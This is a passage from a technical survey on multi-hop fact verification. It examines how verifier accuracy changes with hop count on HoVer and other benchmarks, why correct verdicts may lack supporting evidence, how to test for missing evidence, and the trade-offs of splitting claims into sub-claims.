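BERT made almost twice as many errors as people did overall, but it didn't get steadily worse with each hop. It was most accurate on 3-hop claims, and only 1.2 points less accurate at four hops than at two, while search gets much worse over the same range. People's accuracy did drop with each hop, but the sample had only 100 claims, so the whole drop amounts to about two claims.

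The last row complicates BERT's result because the wording of a claim can hint at its label, and these hints were more useful on 3-hop and 4-hop claims than on 2-hop ones. Adding the evidence raised accuracy by 22 points at two hops, 16 at three and 15 at four. BERT may therefore have made less use of the evidence as the amount of evidence grew, and the hints may have hidden this decline.

### Scores by hop

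Models not trained on HoVer decline more clearly. The table shows macro-F1 scores on gold evidence, as reported in *ReflectFact*. DeBERTaV3-NLI is a small model trained on FEVER and similar datasets to judge whether one text follows from another. Qwen3 and GPT-4o-mini are general language models that give a verdict in one pass, while the ReflectFact method runs GPT-4o-mini through a series of checked steps.

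| System | HoVer, 2 hops | HoVer, 3 hops | HoVer, 4 hops | EX-FEVER, 2 hops | EX-FEVER, 3 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTaV3-NLI | 73.9 | 63.9 | 51.7 | 69.3 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3 | 76.1 | 74.5 | 59.7 | 79.6 | 73.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.7 | 73.1 | 68.9 | 80.1 | 72.1 |
| ReflectFact | 83.3 | 76.9 | 73.7 | 86.7 | 80.6 |

At four hops, DeBERTaV3-NLI is barely above the 50 that random guessing would score. ReflectFact has the best score in every column, but on HoVer it loses 9.6 points between two and four hops, more than the 7.8 that GPT-4o-mini loses alone. The paper's claim that its method helps most on the longest chains holds on EX-FEVER but not on HoVer, where the gain over GPT-4o-mini is 6.6 points at two hops and 4.9 at four.

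A simple calculation helps to judge how steep these declines are. Suppose a verifier handles each hop correctly with probability $r$, and guesses between the two labels if it gets any hop wrong. Its accuracy on a claim with $n$ hops is then

$$A(n) = r^n + \frac{1 - r^n}{2} = \frac{1 + r^n}{2}$$

HoVer's development set has nearly equal numbers of each label, so macro-F1 approximates accuracy. ReflectFact's 2-hop score implies that $r$ is about 0.82, which predicts 77.2 at three hops and 72.2 at four, close to the actual 76.9 and 73.7. GPT-4o-mini does better at three and four hops than the 69.5 and 64.3 predicted from its 2-hop score. Of the two general models, only Qwen3 does worse than predicted, and only at four hops. Judgement therefore seems to decline about as fast as it would if errors were independent and equally likely at each hop, or more slowly. Search declines much faster, because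 the later documents are harder to find.

HoVer's BERT baseline scored 78.6% on 4-hop claims in 2020, higher than the 73.7 that ReflectFact scored with GPT-4o-mini in 2026. The measures differ slightly, but the gap is still surprising because GPT-4o-mini is far more capable than BERT. BERT had trained on 18,171 HoVer claims, so it could learn how the dataset's annotators decided doubtful cases. Some of newer models' errors on HoVer may therefore come from applying a different standard of proof rather than from losing track of the facts.

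### What larger models can do

The models in that comparison are also small or old. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and the open model used to check ReflectFact's method has 8 billion parameters. Seo and colleagues tested larger models on 300 HoVer examples but didn't separate the results by number of hops. OpenAI's o1 was the most accurate verifier across their 14 datasets when its prompt included nine worked examples. MiniCheck, the small specialised verifier, scored well below it on HoVer. Training on artificial multi-hop examples improved a small verifier on such claims without making it worse on others, so a lack of such training accounts for some of the gap.

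The best evidence on frontier models comes from question answering. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested one leading model each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Zhipu, Alibaba, Google and Meta. Each model was an agent that could open and search a folder of invented financial documents. One five-step question seems to run from a sanctions notice to a subsidiary, then to a trading partner in a fund's books, and then to the person who must end the deal under the fund's rules.

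Sánchez ran every question three times in each of two conditions. In the "clean" condition, the folder held only the documents that contained the answer. This is close to gold evidence, although the agent still had to find the right passages. In the "buried" condition, the folder also held irrelevant documents. The table shows percentage accuracy as clean / buried.

| Model | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
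|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol (OpenAI) | 100 / 100 | 92.6 / 77.8 | 76.5 / 74.5 | 66.7 / 66.7 |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 100 / 100 | 96.3 / 81.5 | 90.2 / 68.0 | 66.7 / 71.4 |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | 100 / 95.8 | 96.3 / 88.9 | 82.3 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 66.7 |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 100 / 95.8 | 96.3 / 85.2 | 84.3 / 66.7 | 66.7 / 52.4 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro (Google) | 100 / 91.7 | 88.9 / 70.4 | 88.0 / 66.7 | 57.1 / 38.1 |
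| Muse-Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 100 / 100 | 84.6 / 74.1 | 85.4 / 72.5 | 55.0 / 47.6 |

On 2-step questions, the models scored at or near 100% with or without irrelevant documents. Without them, average accuracy across the six models fell from 100% at two steps to 93%, 84% and 66% as the chains grew. Adding irrelevant documents lowered it by another 3 to 14 points, depending on the number of steps. Chain length therefore mattered more than irrelevant documents, and frontier models still made many errors on long chains even with little to search through. They were also poor at recognising those errors. GPT-5.6-sol put its confidence at 90 or higher, out of 100, for every answer it gave without irrelevant documents, but only 83% of those answers were right.

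However, Sánchez assigned the step counts when writing the questions and did not prove that each question needs that many documents. The set has only 41 questions, seven of them with five steps, so a single five-step question changes a score in the table by 14 points. Two of the 41 contradict their own source documents. The automatic grader also rejected some correct answers because of their format, such as a date written another way. Accepting these formats would have changed 46 grades from wrong to right, about 3% of the total. Differences between neighbouring cells therefore mean little, but the gap between two steps and five appears in all six models.

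*VAKRA* (2026), a benchmark in which models chain together calls to software tools, supports the same conclusion. As the chains lengthened, accuracy fell by over 50% for every model except GPT-5.5. Neither test involves giving a verdict on a claim. Giving a verdict is easier in one respect, because a verifier that loses track of the reasoning may still guess correctly from two or three labels.

### Between the evidence and the verdict

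Accuracy by hop doesn't show where in the verdict step an error arose. Pavlíček and colleagues traced this for 293 claims: 100 from FEVER, 93 from the 2019 contest and 100 from AVeriTeC. They used Qwen 3.5, an open model with 9 billion parameters, to judge the claims. For the first test, they built small collections containing little besides the evidence annotators had marked, so that almost any search would find it.

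A single search retrieved the complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still got 78 of the 293 verdicts wrong, and in 56 of those cases the judge had the complete evidence. The most common error was to answer NEI for a Supported or Refuted claim. This happened 34 times, and the judge had the complete evidence in 33 of those cases.

The judge answered NEI in 15 of these 33 cases. In the other 18 it gave a different answer, and the program's validation rules changed the verdict to NEI. These rules are meant to block verdicts that the system cannot support with a passage. The researchers sorted the cases with help from Anthropic's Claude, so the finer categories below are tentative, but the split between 15 and 18 comes directly from the saved replies.

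| Reason for the NEI verdict | Claims |
|---|---|
| Rule: the verdict contradicted the judge's own reasoning | 5 |
| Rule: no single passage had the required rating | 3 |
| Rule: the evidence did not establish who said what, and when | 8 |
| Rule: the judge reported a conflict without passages on both sides | 2 |
| Judge: would not infer the verdict from an incompatible property | 5 |
| Judge: unsure about an unusual paraphrase | 2 |
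| Judge: did not accept a claim's dubious origin as a refutation | 4 |
| Judge: did not do a calculation or make an evaluation | 4 |

In 10 of the 18 cases, the rule replaced a correct verdict. The check on who said what accounted for most of these cases, partly because any word on a list of reporting verbs triggers it. For example, it ran on the claim "35% of revenue goes to states" because it treated "states" as a verb.

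In five other cases, the judge's verdict contradicted its own reasoning. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The judge's input included a sentence stating that the holiday does honour them, and its reasoning concluded that the claim was false, but its verdict was "supported". A rule detected the mismatch but could only change the verdict to NEI. Taking the label from the judge's ratings of the passages would have given the right answer in all five cases.

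In two of the three cases in the table's second row, two passages together supported the claim, and the judge correctly answered Supported. It had also correctly rated each passage as partial support, but the rule required one passage that supported the claim by itself. The same rule could reject a correct verdict on any multi-hop claim, a weakness it shares with the 2018 contest entry that took a vote over single sentences.

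The judge's own NEI verdicts mostly reflect a strict standard of proof. It did not treat a passage calling *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* a science-fiction film as refuting the claim that it is a horror film, although the annotators did. On some AVeriTeC claims, it had the two counts needed to check a percentage but did not divide them. A different prompt could fix some of these errors by stating which inferences the judge may make.

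A larger judge didn't solve the problem. Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models identical evidence for the same claims, 215 of which were Supported or Refuted. Of these 215 claims, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model ended with NEI on 17, the 27-billion model on 37 and the 122-billion model on 28. The other seven models ended with NEI on 40 to 82. The researchers hadn't checked whether the evidence was complete, so some of the NEI verdicts may have been reasonable.

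Most of the 293 claims are short and the paper doesn't report results by hop, so these proportions may not hold for long chains. But they show that a low score on gold evidence can come from the program around the model as well as from how the model reads the evidence.

### The same claims with full collections

Pavlíček and colleagues then replaced the small collections with all of Wikipedia or with the archived web pages for each AVeriTeC claim. Accuracy after a single search fell by 19 points on FEVER, 17 on the 2019 contest claims and 29 on AVeriTeC.

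Missing evidence explains little of the loss in accuracy when the system searched all of Wikipedia instead of the small collections. On FEVER claims that had evidence, correct verdicts fell from 57 to 56 out of 66, and on the contest claims they rose from 44 to 45 out of 62. Almost the entire loss was on claims labelled NEI, where correct verdicts fell from 49 to 14 out of 65. The small collections contained nothing on the subject of 39 of these claims, which made NEI an easy answer. With all of Wikipedia available, the judge read related pages and usually answered Supported or Refuted.

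The fact-checker may have mistaken related text for proof. An attacker who adds an unverifiable phrase to a true claim is trying to cause this error. Some of the new verdicts could also be right, because FEVER's annotators missed some of the usable evidence. The researchers didn't check which explanation fits.

On AVeriTeC, search probably contributed more. Of the 99 claims that cited a web page, only 39 had every cited page in their collection, and the judge received all the cited pages for only six. But accuracy also fell by 33 points on those 39 claims.

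Three more elaborate ways of controlling the search on the full collections did not recover the loss. One had the model judge after each search whether the evidence was sufficient, another used a planned list of questions, and the third let an agent choose its own tools. The first gained 1 to 4 points in a later run under more stable conditions. The agent made 8 to 11 model calls per claim, and its gains and losses were too small to distinguish from chance. On 714 new Wikipedia claims, the agent scored 1.5 points below a single search.

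The study provides less evidence about the method best suited to multi-hop claims, which finds a bridge entity and puts its name into the next query. This method lowered accuracy by 14 to 23 points, but the team tested it only on the small collections, where one search already found everything. The 9-billion-parameter model also often failed to write its plan in the required format, and the scoring counted each such failure as an error even when the judge still gave a verdict.

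### Why more hops could make judgement harder

One possible cause is that the model fails to work out what a claim refers to. HoVer's longer claims often span several sentences linked by pronouns. In the 4-hop claim about the Ford Fusion, the second sentence says that the 1997 rookie of the year drives "it". The gold evidence contains all the missing names, but the model must still match "it" to the car, the car to the Fusion and the rookie to Patrick Carpentier.

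ReflectFact replaces descriptions with names in a separate first stage. It writes a question about each description, such as which band recorded "Make Them Gold", answers it from the evidence, and puts the name into the claim. In the second stage it asks about each part of the rewritten claim, and in the third it reaches a verdict from the answers. In a sample of 40 errors, four arose in the first stage, 33 in the second and three in the third. References therefore don't seem to be the main obstacle once a system deals with them separately, although a wrong name in the first stage could cause an error that only becomes visible later.

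Verdicts may also go wrong because the model answers from memory and ignores the evidence. ReflectFact checks for this by asking each question again without the evidence. If the two answers match, the first may have come from memory, so the model must answer once more and quote the passage that supports its answer. The answers can also match when the model read the evidence correctly but already had the fact in memory, so the check often repeats sound work.

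Without this check, ReflectFact's score fell by 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2 points on 2-hop, 3-hop and 4-hop HoVer claims, and by 2.5 and 2.7 points on 2-hop and 3-hop EX-FEVER claims. The loss grows with the number of hops, as expected if early errors carry forward. But 1.2 points on HoVer's 4-hop claims is only about a dozen verdicts, and differences this small can arise by chance. When Pavlíček and colleagues repeated a run with identical settings, 20 of 293 verdicts changed, although most of the changes cancelled out.

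A language model's memory probably causes few errors on these datasets because the claims come from Wikipedia, which is in the training data, so memory and evidence usually agree. Claims about recent events would be a harder test. The error sample also suggests that invented facts are a bigger problem than outdated memory. Of the 33 errors in the question stage, about 24 involved facts the model made up even though the correct evidence was in its prompt.

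Removing the other check, which re-examines each reasoning step, lowered the score more, by 2.7 points at two hops, 3.1 at three and 3.8 at four. This fits a third explanation, that models fail to connect facts they handle correctly one at a time.

*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked two models multi-hop questions and also asked about each fact separately. When Llama 3 8B answered correctly about every separate fact, it still got the combined question wrong 41% of the time at two hops and 59% at both three and four. For GPT-J, an older and weaker model, the failure rate was 56% at two hops, 73% at three and 81% at four.

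The team also examined the models' internal states by copying them, layer by layer, into another prompt and reading what the model wrote. On questions the models got wrong, facts from later in the chain were less likely to appear in the early layers. A model could recall a fact when asked about it directly but not when it had to identify the fact through a description. On 4-hop questions the models answered correctly, the final answer sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the first bridge entity. The models may therefore reach some answers by association, without working through the chain in order.

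This evidence applies only partly to verifiers. The models had to recall everything, and both are small by current standards. A verifier given gold evidence doesn't need to recall the facts, and one that writes out its steps can state each bridge entity before using it. The result is most relevant to verifiers that give a label without writing out their steps first.

### How much of the decline comes from the test

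HoVer's 4-hop claims are also much longer than its 2-hop claims and come with more evidence to read. A long claim that needed only one document might be harder too, and the scores by hop can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the number of hops.

HoVer's label balance affects models trained on it. In the training data, 72% of 2-hop claims are Supported, compared with 54% of 3-hop claims and 41% of 4-hop claims. In the development data, the shares are 46%, 53% and 49%. A model that learns to label short claims as Supported will therefore do badly on the 2-hop test claims, which may be why BERT was less accurate on them than on 3-hop claims. BERT also trained on three times as many 2-hop claims as 4-hop claims, which would tend to improve its accuracy on 2-hop claims. Neither imbalance can explain GPT-4o-mini's decline, because it was not trained on HoVer.

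Labelling errors could affect any model, and HoVer's labelling procedure varied with the number of hops. Five annotators voted on every 3-hop and 4-hop claim, but the original 2-hop claims were automatically labelled Supported once checkers agreed that they matched the source question and answer. One of these 2-hop claims is that Carpentier "currently drives" a Ford Fusion, while according to the evidence he "competed" in one. A strict verifier could reasonably reject the claim, and this would be scored as an error.

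Longer claims may be harder to label correctly. Seo and colleagues found ambiguous examples across their 14 datasets, and the most common cause of the ambiguity, at 38%, was a document with incomplete or indirect information. Each extra hop adds a document that could have this fault. Jiang and colleagues don't break down by number of hops how often HoVer's extra annotator disagreed with the labels. If disagreement rises with the number of hops, part of the apparent decline in judgement comes from less reliable labels.

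HoVer would allow a cleaner comparison because its annotators built 4-hop claims by extending 2-hop ones. A researcher could give a verifier the short and long versions of the same claim, each with its gold evidence, and have people recheck the labels. Padding the short version with words that don't change its meaning would separate the effect of length from that of the extra hops.

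## Does a correct verdict mean the evidence was found?

A verifier can give the right verdict without finding the evidence for it. Jiang and colleagues' complete baseline on HoVer searched Wikipedia and then judged each claim using what it had found. Its verdicts were correct 73.7% of the time, but only 14.5% of all its verdicts were correct and also came with evidence from every document the claim required. A model given no evidence was right 63.7% of the time.

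The 14.5% is the HoVer score, the share of claims for which the verifier gives the correct label and retrieves at least one supporting fact from every required document:

$$\text{HoVer score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\Big[\hat{y}_i = y_i \ \wedge\ \forall d \in D_i:\ \hat{E}_i \cap F_{i,d} \neq \varnothing\Big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of claims, $y_i$ the correct label, $\hat{y}_i$ the verifier's label and $\hat{E}_i$ the sentences it retrieved. $D_i$ is the set of documents that claim $i$ requires, and $F_{i,d}$ contains the supporting sentences in document $d$.

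The HoVer score is more lenient than the FEVER score in one respect, because one sentence per document is enough even if the annotators marked two. But it requires evidence for every claim, whereas the FEVER score requires none for NEI claims. A verifier that finds no evidence and always answers Not Supported correctly labels about half of HoVer's 4,000 development claims, but its HoVer score is zero.

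| | Correct verdicts | HoVer score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, claim only | 63.7% | not applicable |
| BERT trained on gold evidence, tested on search results | 67.6% | 14.9% |
| BERT trained and tested on search results | 73.7% | 14.5% |
| People (100 claims) | 88.0% | 81.0% |

People's scores drop by 7 points when they also have to find the evidence, and the baseline's drops by 59. Training on search results raised accuracy by 6 points without improving the HoVer score. Search results on HoVer are usually incomplete, so many training claims labelled Supported come with evidence that doesn't support them. The model probably learns to answer Supported anyway.

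Finding more of the evidence doesn't always make newer systems more accurate either. Pavlíček and colleagues searched all of Wikipedia for evidence on 100 FEVER claims, 66 of which had gold evidence marked by annotators. Word matching retrieved complete evidence for 43 of the 66, and adding vector search raised this to 54. Accuracy was 66% with word matching alone and 62% with the combination. A repeat run of the combination scored 66%, so the difference is probably noise, but retrieving complete evidence for 11 more claims had no visible effect on accuracy. Some of the correct verdicts may have rested on good evidence that the annotators never marked.

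### When part of the evidence is enough

Some verdicts are justified even though the evidence is incomplete. A verifier can reject a conjunction as soon as it finds that one part is false. For example, FEVER includes the claim "Sindh borders Indian states and is in India". Its gold evidence is a single sentence about Sindh's role in Pakistan's industry and the two Pakistani seaports in Sindh. That sentence places Sindh in Pakistan, which refutes the second half of the claim, so the verifier doesn't need to check the borders.

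If the claim ended with "is in Pakistan" instead, the same sentence would not settle the first conjunct. Sindh does border Indian states, so Supported would be the correct label, but a verifier that chose it from this sentence alone would have no evidence about the border. Evidence that doesn't settle every conjunct can justify Refuted if it contradicts one of them, but it can't justify Supported.

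Multi-hop claims allow fewer of these shortcuts because a piece of evidence may contradict the claim only when combined with a second fact, as in the claim about Michelle Obama's husband.

Because a Supported verdict requires complete evidence, only part of the gap on HoVer can be harmless. The baseline gave a correct verdict without the full evidence on 59.2% of claims, or about 2,370 of the 4,000. Even if these include all 2,000 Not Supported claims, and the baseline had good grounds for rejecting each one, the other 370 or so must be Supported claims that it accepted without evidence from every required document. That is nearly a fifth of all Supported claims. The real number is probably higher, because the baseline is unlikely to have judged every Not Supported claim correctly. But some of these verdicts may have rested on pages that contain the same facts but aren't on HoVer's list.

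### How a verifier can be right without the evidence

The wording of a claim can hint at its label. Random guessing would score 50% on HoVer's development set. The model that saw only the claim scored almost 14 points higher than that, and the full baseline, which also searched for evidence, gained only 10 more. Many of HoVer's false claims are altered versions of true ones. A program swapped one name for another of the same type, a language model replaced a word, or an annotator negated the claim. These changes can leave clues, such as an unlikely combination of names.

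In 2019, Tal Schuster and others found that most FEVER claims with a negation word are Refuted, so a model can often get the label from "not" alone. Jiang and colleagues cite this finding, and they therefore kept only some of the negated 2-hop claims in HoVer and made sure that 60% of these had no explicit negation word.

A model may also answer from memory. BERT was pretrained on Wikipedia before it was trained on HoVer, so its claim-only score may reflect remembered facts as well as hints in the wording, and the test can't separate the two. A correct answer from memory still gives the user no source to check.

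A verifier can also match each part of a claim to a different passage without checking that the passages are about the same thing. For example, it is false that the Rodney King riots took place in the largest county by area in the contiguous United States. One page places the riots in Los Angeles County, and another uses exactly those words to describe San Bernardino County. A verifier that scores the passages separately finds a good match for both halves of the claim and may accept it. It would also accept the true claim that the riots took place in the most populous county, again without checking that both passages are about the same county. A test with only true claims of this type would not reveal the problem.

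Researchers first studied this failure in question answering. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a BERT model that used only single-hop reasoning. It scored 67 F1 (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) on HotpotQA, comparable to the best multi-hop models of the time. People who didn't see all the necessary paragraphs still answered over 80% of the questions. Some questions can be answered this way because they ask for such a specific type of entity that only one candidate fits, and others because they contain redundant facts. HoVer's 2-hop claims came from HotpotQA, so some of them may have the same weakness.

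In 2020, Harsh Trivedi and colleagues called answering without combining facts across passages "disconnected reasoning". *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) cites their work as a precedent for its own work on verifiers. *MuSiQue* (2021) tried to prevent disconnected reasoning by joining two simple questions only if the answer to one is a named entity that appears in the other, then selecting combinations that seem to require both steps.

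### Removing a fact that the verdict needs

A more direct test is to delete a necessary fact and see whether the verdict changes. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues ran this test on three BERT-family models in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (2022). They took claims that all three models had labelled correctly from gold evidence, then removed a sentence or phrase from that evidence. For example, refuting "The Endless River is an album by a band formed in 1967" takes one sentence that names the band as Pink Floyd and another that dates its founding to 1965. If either sentence is removed, the remaining evidence no longer settles the claim.

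The team collected 1,000 cases in which all three models still treated the evidence as sufficient after the removal. Human annotators disagreed in 430 of them. The models did worst in the 200 cases where the evidence for a HoVer claim had lost a whole sentence and all three still called the claim Supported, the one verdict that incomplete evidence can't justify. Annotators judged the evidence insufficient in 156 of these. That is not an overall failure rate, because the team deliberately collected equal numbers of cases where the models accepted the remaining evidence, rejected it, or disagreed with one another.

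When all three models agreed that evidence was insufficient, people agreed with them in 972 of 1,000 cases. The models were much more reliable when they judged evidence insufficient than when they judged it sufficient. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that the models relied on patterns in the claims or on memorized facts, but the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

They then used the same deletions for training. When two of the models judged the evidence insufficient after a deletion, the third learned to treat that example as lacking support. They also added irrelevant sentences that shared many words with the claim, so that word overlap alone would be unreliable. On the HoVer deletion cases, a majority vote of the three retrained models raised macro-F1 from 65.9 to 79.1. On ordinary HoVer claims, it rose only from 82.7 to 83.7, so the standard test barely reflected a large improvement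 in how the models handled missing evidence.

Qiu and colleagues examined how models learn the wrong thing from NEI training examples. An NEI claim has no gold evidence, so dataset makers have to decide what to put in its place. Some use an empty field or a fixed phrase meaning "no evidence". A model can then learn to recognise the placeholder instead of judging whether evidence is sufficient.

To test this on HoVer, the team removed one supporting fact from each claim's evidence and relabelled the claim NEI. The table shows a baseline model's results after two kinds of training. NEI F1 combines the share of NEI cases the model recognises with the share of its NEI verdicts that are correct.

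| NEI examples in training | Missing-hop cases recognised as NEI | Missing-hop cases called Supported | NEI F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder text | 0% | 43.1% | 0.000 |
| Evidence with one fact removed | 75.6% | 9.7% | 0.835 |

The model trained on placeholders had an NEI F1 of 1.000 when the test also used placeholders. A developer who ran only that test would conclude that the model never missed a case of insufficient evidence.

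One HoVer claim is "Brett Herron's team competes in the Pro14 and the European Rugby Champions Cup". Checking it requires knowing which team Herron plays for and which competitions that team enters. With one supporting fact removed, the placeholder-trained model gave Supported a probability of 98.1% and NEI zero. An attacker could exploit this confidence with a claim that is false in the part the evidence doesn't cover, as long as the rest matches a page the verifier will find.

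Nobody checked by hand that the HoVer cases lacked sufficient evidence. Some may still have enough, because a deleted fact can be irrelevant or appear again elsewhere. Atanasova and colleagues' annotations give a rough idea of how often this happens. In their 600 HoVer cases with a deleted sentence, people judged the remaining evidence insufficient in 543, so about 10% still had enough. Errors at that rate could not explain why a model recognised no missing-hop cases at all. The 0.835 is harder to interpret because the training and test cases came from the same procedure, so the model may have learned partly to detect that the evidence was one sentence short.

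The team checked 54 cases where the evidence was on the right topic but didn't settle the claim. The cases came from SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims and research abstracts. A small verifier trained on placeholders labelled none of them "not enough information" (NEI) and labelled 87% Supported. Training on a mixture of five kinds of NEI example raised the share labelled NEI to about 92%.

Language models without special training may not have this problem, but a developer can accidentally train away their ability to detect missing evidence. Qwen2.5-7B, a general model from 2024, identified 96% of the 54 cases with no training on the task, although it also answered NEI too often on the wider test. It identified only 1% after training with placeholders and 86% after training on the mixture.

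### Checking each step for missing evidence

Recent methods check the evidence for every step of the reasoning, not only for the final answer. They come from question answering, so their results may not carry over exactly to verdicts on claims.

*StepGap* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the problems into three types. A step may contradict the evidence, the evidence may be about the wrong thing, or the evidence may be relevant but insufficient, which the paper calls a "missing bridge". In its checker, a language model tests whether the step addresses the right entity and looks for a supporting quotation. A smaller model then judges whether the quotation establishes the step. The repairs for the three types are, respectively, to withdraw the statement, search again, and search for the missing link.

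One question is where the designer of the Peter and Paul Fortress died. The correct answer is Saint Petersburg, but the retrieved sentence mentions the city only as the location of the fortress. A system could copy the city's name and be right by coincidence. StepGap flagged a missing bridge. A smaller model trained to imitate StepGap accepted the step because it stopped checking once it found a relevant quotation.

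On 181 human-labelled steps, StepGap scored an F1 of 72.0 for detecting problems, compared with 70.1 for a checker that used only a language model. With so few steps, the difference could easily be chance. The set included only nine missing bridges, the problem most relevant to multi-hop claims, which is too few to measure how well StepGap detects them.

StepGap also flagged a problem in 12 of the 13 questions that the tested system answered correctly. Ji and colleagues interpret these as lucky answers, but about 29% of the steps StepGap flags are false alarms. It flagged a smaller share of the questions answered incorrectly, 56 of 69, so a flag was a poor indicator of whether the final answer was right.

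The team then used the checker to train Qwen2.5-7B, rewarding steps that had enough evidence. When the simplest reward only distinguished steps with a problem from those without one, retrieved quotations supported 38.2% of the statements in the model's answers. Rewarding the right repair for each type of problem raised this to 71.5%. The share of exactly correct answers rose by only 2 to 4 percentage points, so accuracy again reflected little of the change in evidence. The comparison may overstate the improvement in support, because similar automatic judgements determined both the reward and the measure of support. On Llama 3.1 8B, the method lowered the share of correct answers from 28.1% to 25.4%.

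*SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) corrects a model's reasoning while the model is still producing it. The model writes one short statement at a time, each linking two entities by a relation. A separate verifier, trained on examples of valid and faulty steps, compares each statement with the passages. If the statement lacks support, the verifier returns an explanation of the problem and a suggested correction, and the model rewrites the statement before moving on.

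This method raised average accuracy from 76.7% to 85.6% across three sets of questions and five models. Asking each model to check its own steps lowered accuracy to 75.2%, so the benefit came from the separate verifier. The gains were smaller with stronger models, at about 3 points for both Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 mini on 300 questions each.

Kwon and colleagues also removed one necessary passage from the evidence. Three small models still answered 44.9% of the questions correctly, which suggests that they often used memory or a shortcut. When the verifier could report the missing evidence and write a search query for it, accuracy rose to 85.8%. This is the most useful result for multi-hop claims, because the system noticed a gap and searched for the missing document. But the main results are accuracy figures, so they don't show how many of the correct answers had evidence for every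 step.

The supplied passages may not fully support the correct answer to some test questions. The team's program found no complete path from the passages to the correct answer for 3% of HotpotQA's validation questions and 14% of MuSiQue's. Some of these failures may be the program's own errors, but a system can answer the remaining questions correctly only by going beyond the evidence.

### What to ask when a system reports only accuracy

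A useful first check is to compare a system's score with what it would get on the same claims without any evidence. On HoVer, the score without evidence is 63.7%, which makes a score of 73.7% look much less impressive. Uneven labels can also make a score less impressive. In Pavlíček and colleagues' sample of 100 AVeriTeC claims, always answering Refuted would score 66%, while their system scored 65% even with the annotators' own evidence.

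Another useful figure is how many correct Supported verdicts came with evidence for every part of the claim. Combining these with Refuted verdicts hides missing evidence, because one contradiction can be enough to refute a claim. A person should read a sample of the verdicts that seem to lack evidence, since the system may have found a good source that the benchmark doesn't list.

The developer should be able to report how often the system still answers Supported after a fact it needs is removed from the evidence. Qiu and colleagues recommend reporting wrong Supported and wrong Refuted verdicts separately, giving results for each way of constructing insufficient evidence, and stating whether people checked the cases. For compound claims, the test should include relevant evidence with one link missing, because a system can score perfectly on empty evidence and zero on missing hops. The developer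 should also repeat the test after any further training, because Qwen2.5-7B lost the ability to recognize a missing link while its score on placeholders rose to 100%.

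## Does splitting a claim into parts solve the problem?

Decomposition means splitting a claim into smaller sub-claims and checking them one by one. The main argument for it is that a verifier that must judge every part separately can't accept a claim just because most of it matches the evidence. Many verifiers built on language models now work this way, but the results are mixed. In tests by Eliav and colleagues, telling models to split claims slightly lowered their accuracy when that was the only instruction.

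### Splitting a 3-hop claim

In its 3-hop version, HoVer's Ford Fusion claim is that the Rookie of the Year in the 1997 CART season drives a Ford Fusion, a car introduced for the 2006 model year, in the NASCAR Sprint Cup Series. A verifier could split it like this:

1. It resolves the description by asking who was Rookie of the Year in the 1997 CART season. A search returns Patrick Carpentier.
2. It writes three sub-claims: (a) Carpentier was the 1997 CART Rookie of the Year, (b) Carpentier drives a Ford Fusion in the NASCAR Sprint Cup Series, and (c) the Ford Fusion was introduced for the 2006 model year.
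3. It puts them in order. Sub-claim (b) has to wait for Carpentier's name, but (c) can be checked at any time.
4. It searches for evidence on each sub-claim and gives each a label.
5. It combines the labels. The claim is Supported only if all three sub-claims are.

Sub-claim (a) prevents the error in the *War Dogs* example because it lets the verifier still check the description, though it looks redundant when the verifier has just found Carpentier's name.

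A simpler system writes all the sub-claims at once and checks them independently. This is enough for "Janet Leigh was from New York and was an author", because both halves are about a named person. It works badly for the Fusion claim, where (b) would have to be about an unnamed "Rookie of the Year".

*Fact-Checking Complex Claims with Program-Guided Reasoning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with a system called ProgramFC. A language model writes the steps as a short program, and a specialised function carries out each one, such as answering a question or verifying a statement. The program can store the answer "Patrick Carpentier" and insert it into the next step, but if an answer is wrong, every step that depends on it uses the wrong answer too.

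LOREN, a 2022 system by Jiangjie Chen and colleagues, works on phrases instead of sub-claims. It gives each phrase one of the three usual labels, then links these labels to the verdict using Hidey and colleagues' rule for conjunctions. For the Bullitt claim, LOREN could mark "directed" as the faulty phrase without writing new sentences, so it has fewer chances to change the claim's meaning.

### The price of requiring every part to pass

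Gong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Noisy Crowd*, use the strictest rule for combining the results: a claim is true only if every sub-claim is true. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the same three-label rule as LOREN. (Elsewhere the same paper describes its rule as a majority vote, which would let two supported parts outvote a contradicted one.)

Suppose a verifier judges each part correctly with probability $p$, and its errors are independent. For a claim with $n$ parts,

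$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{all parts true}) = p^n$$

$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{one part false}) = (1-p)\,p^{\,n-1}$$

To accept a claim with one falsehood, the verifier has to be wrong about the false part and right about all the others.

| Parts | True claim accepted, $p$ = 95% | One falsehood, accepted, $p$ = 95% | True claim accepted, $p$ = 99% | One falsehood, accepted, $p$ = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
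| 1 | 95% | 5% | 99% | 1% |
| 4 | 81% | 4% | 96% | 1% |
| 10 | 60% | 3% | 90% | 1% |

Rejecting a claim if any part fails blocks falsehoods that an averaged score would let through, but a checker that is 95% accurate on each part will also reject 40% of true 10-part claims. To accept 90% of them, it must be about 99% accurate on each part.

Errors are rarely independent in practice. For example, if the verifier identifies the wrong rookie, sub-claims (a) and (b) will probably both fail. When errors occur in the same claim, fewer true claims are rejected overall. At 95% accuracy per part, a verifier could accept anywhere from 50% of true 10-part claims, if no two errors ever occurred in the same claim, to 95%, if all 10 parts always failed together.

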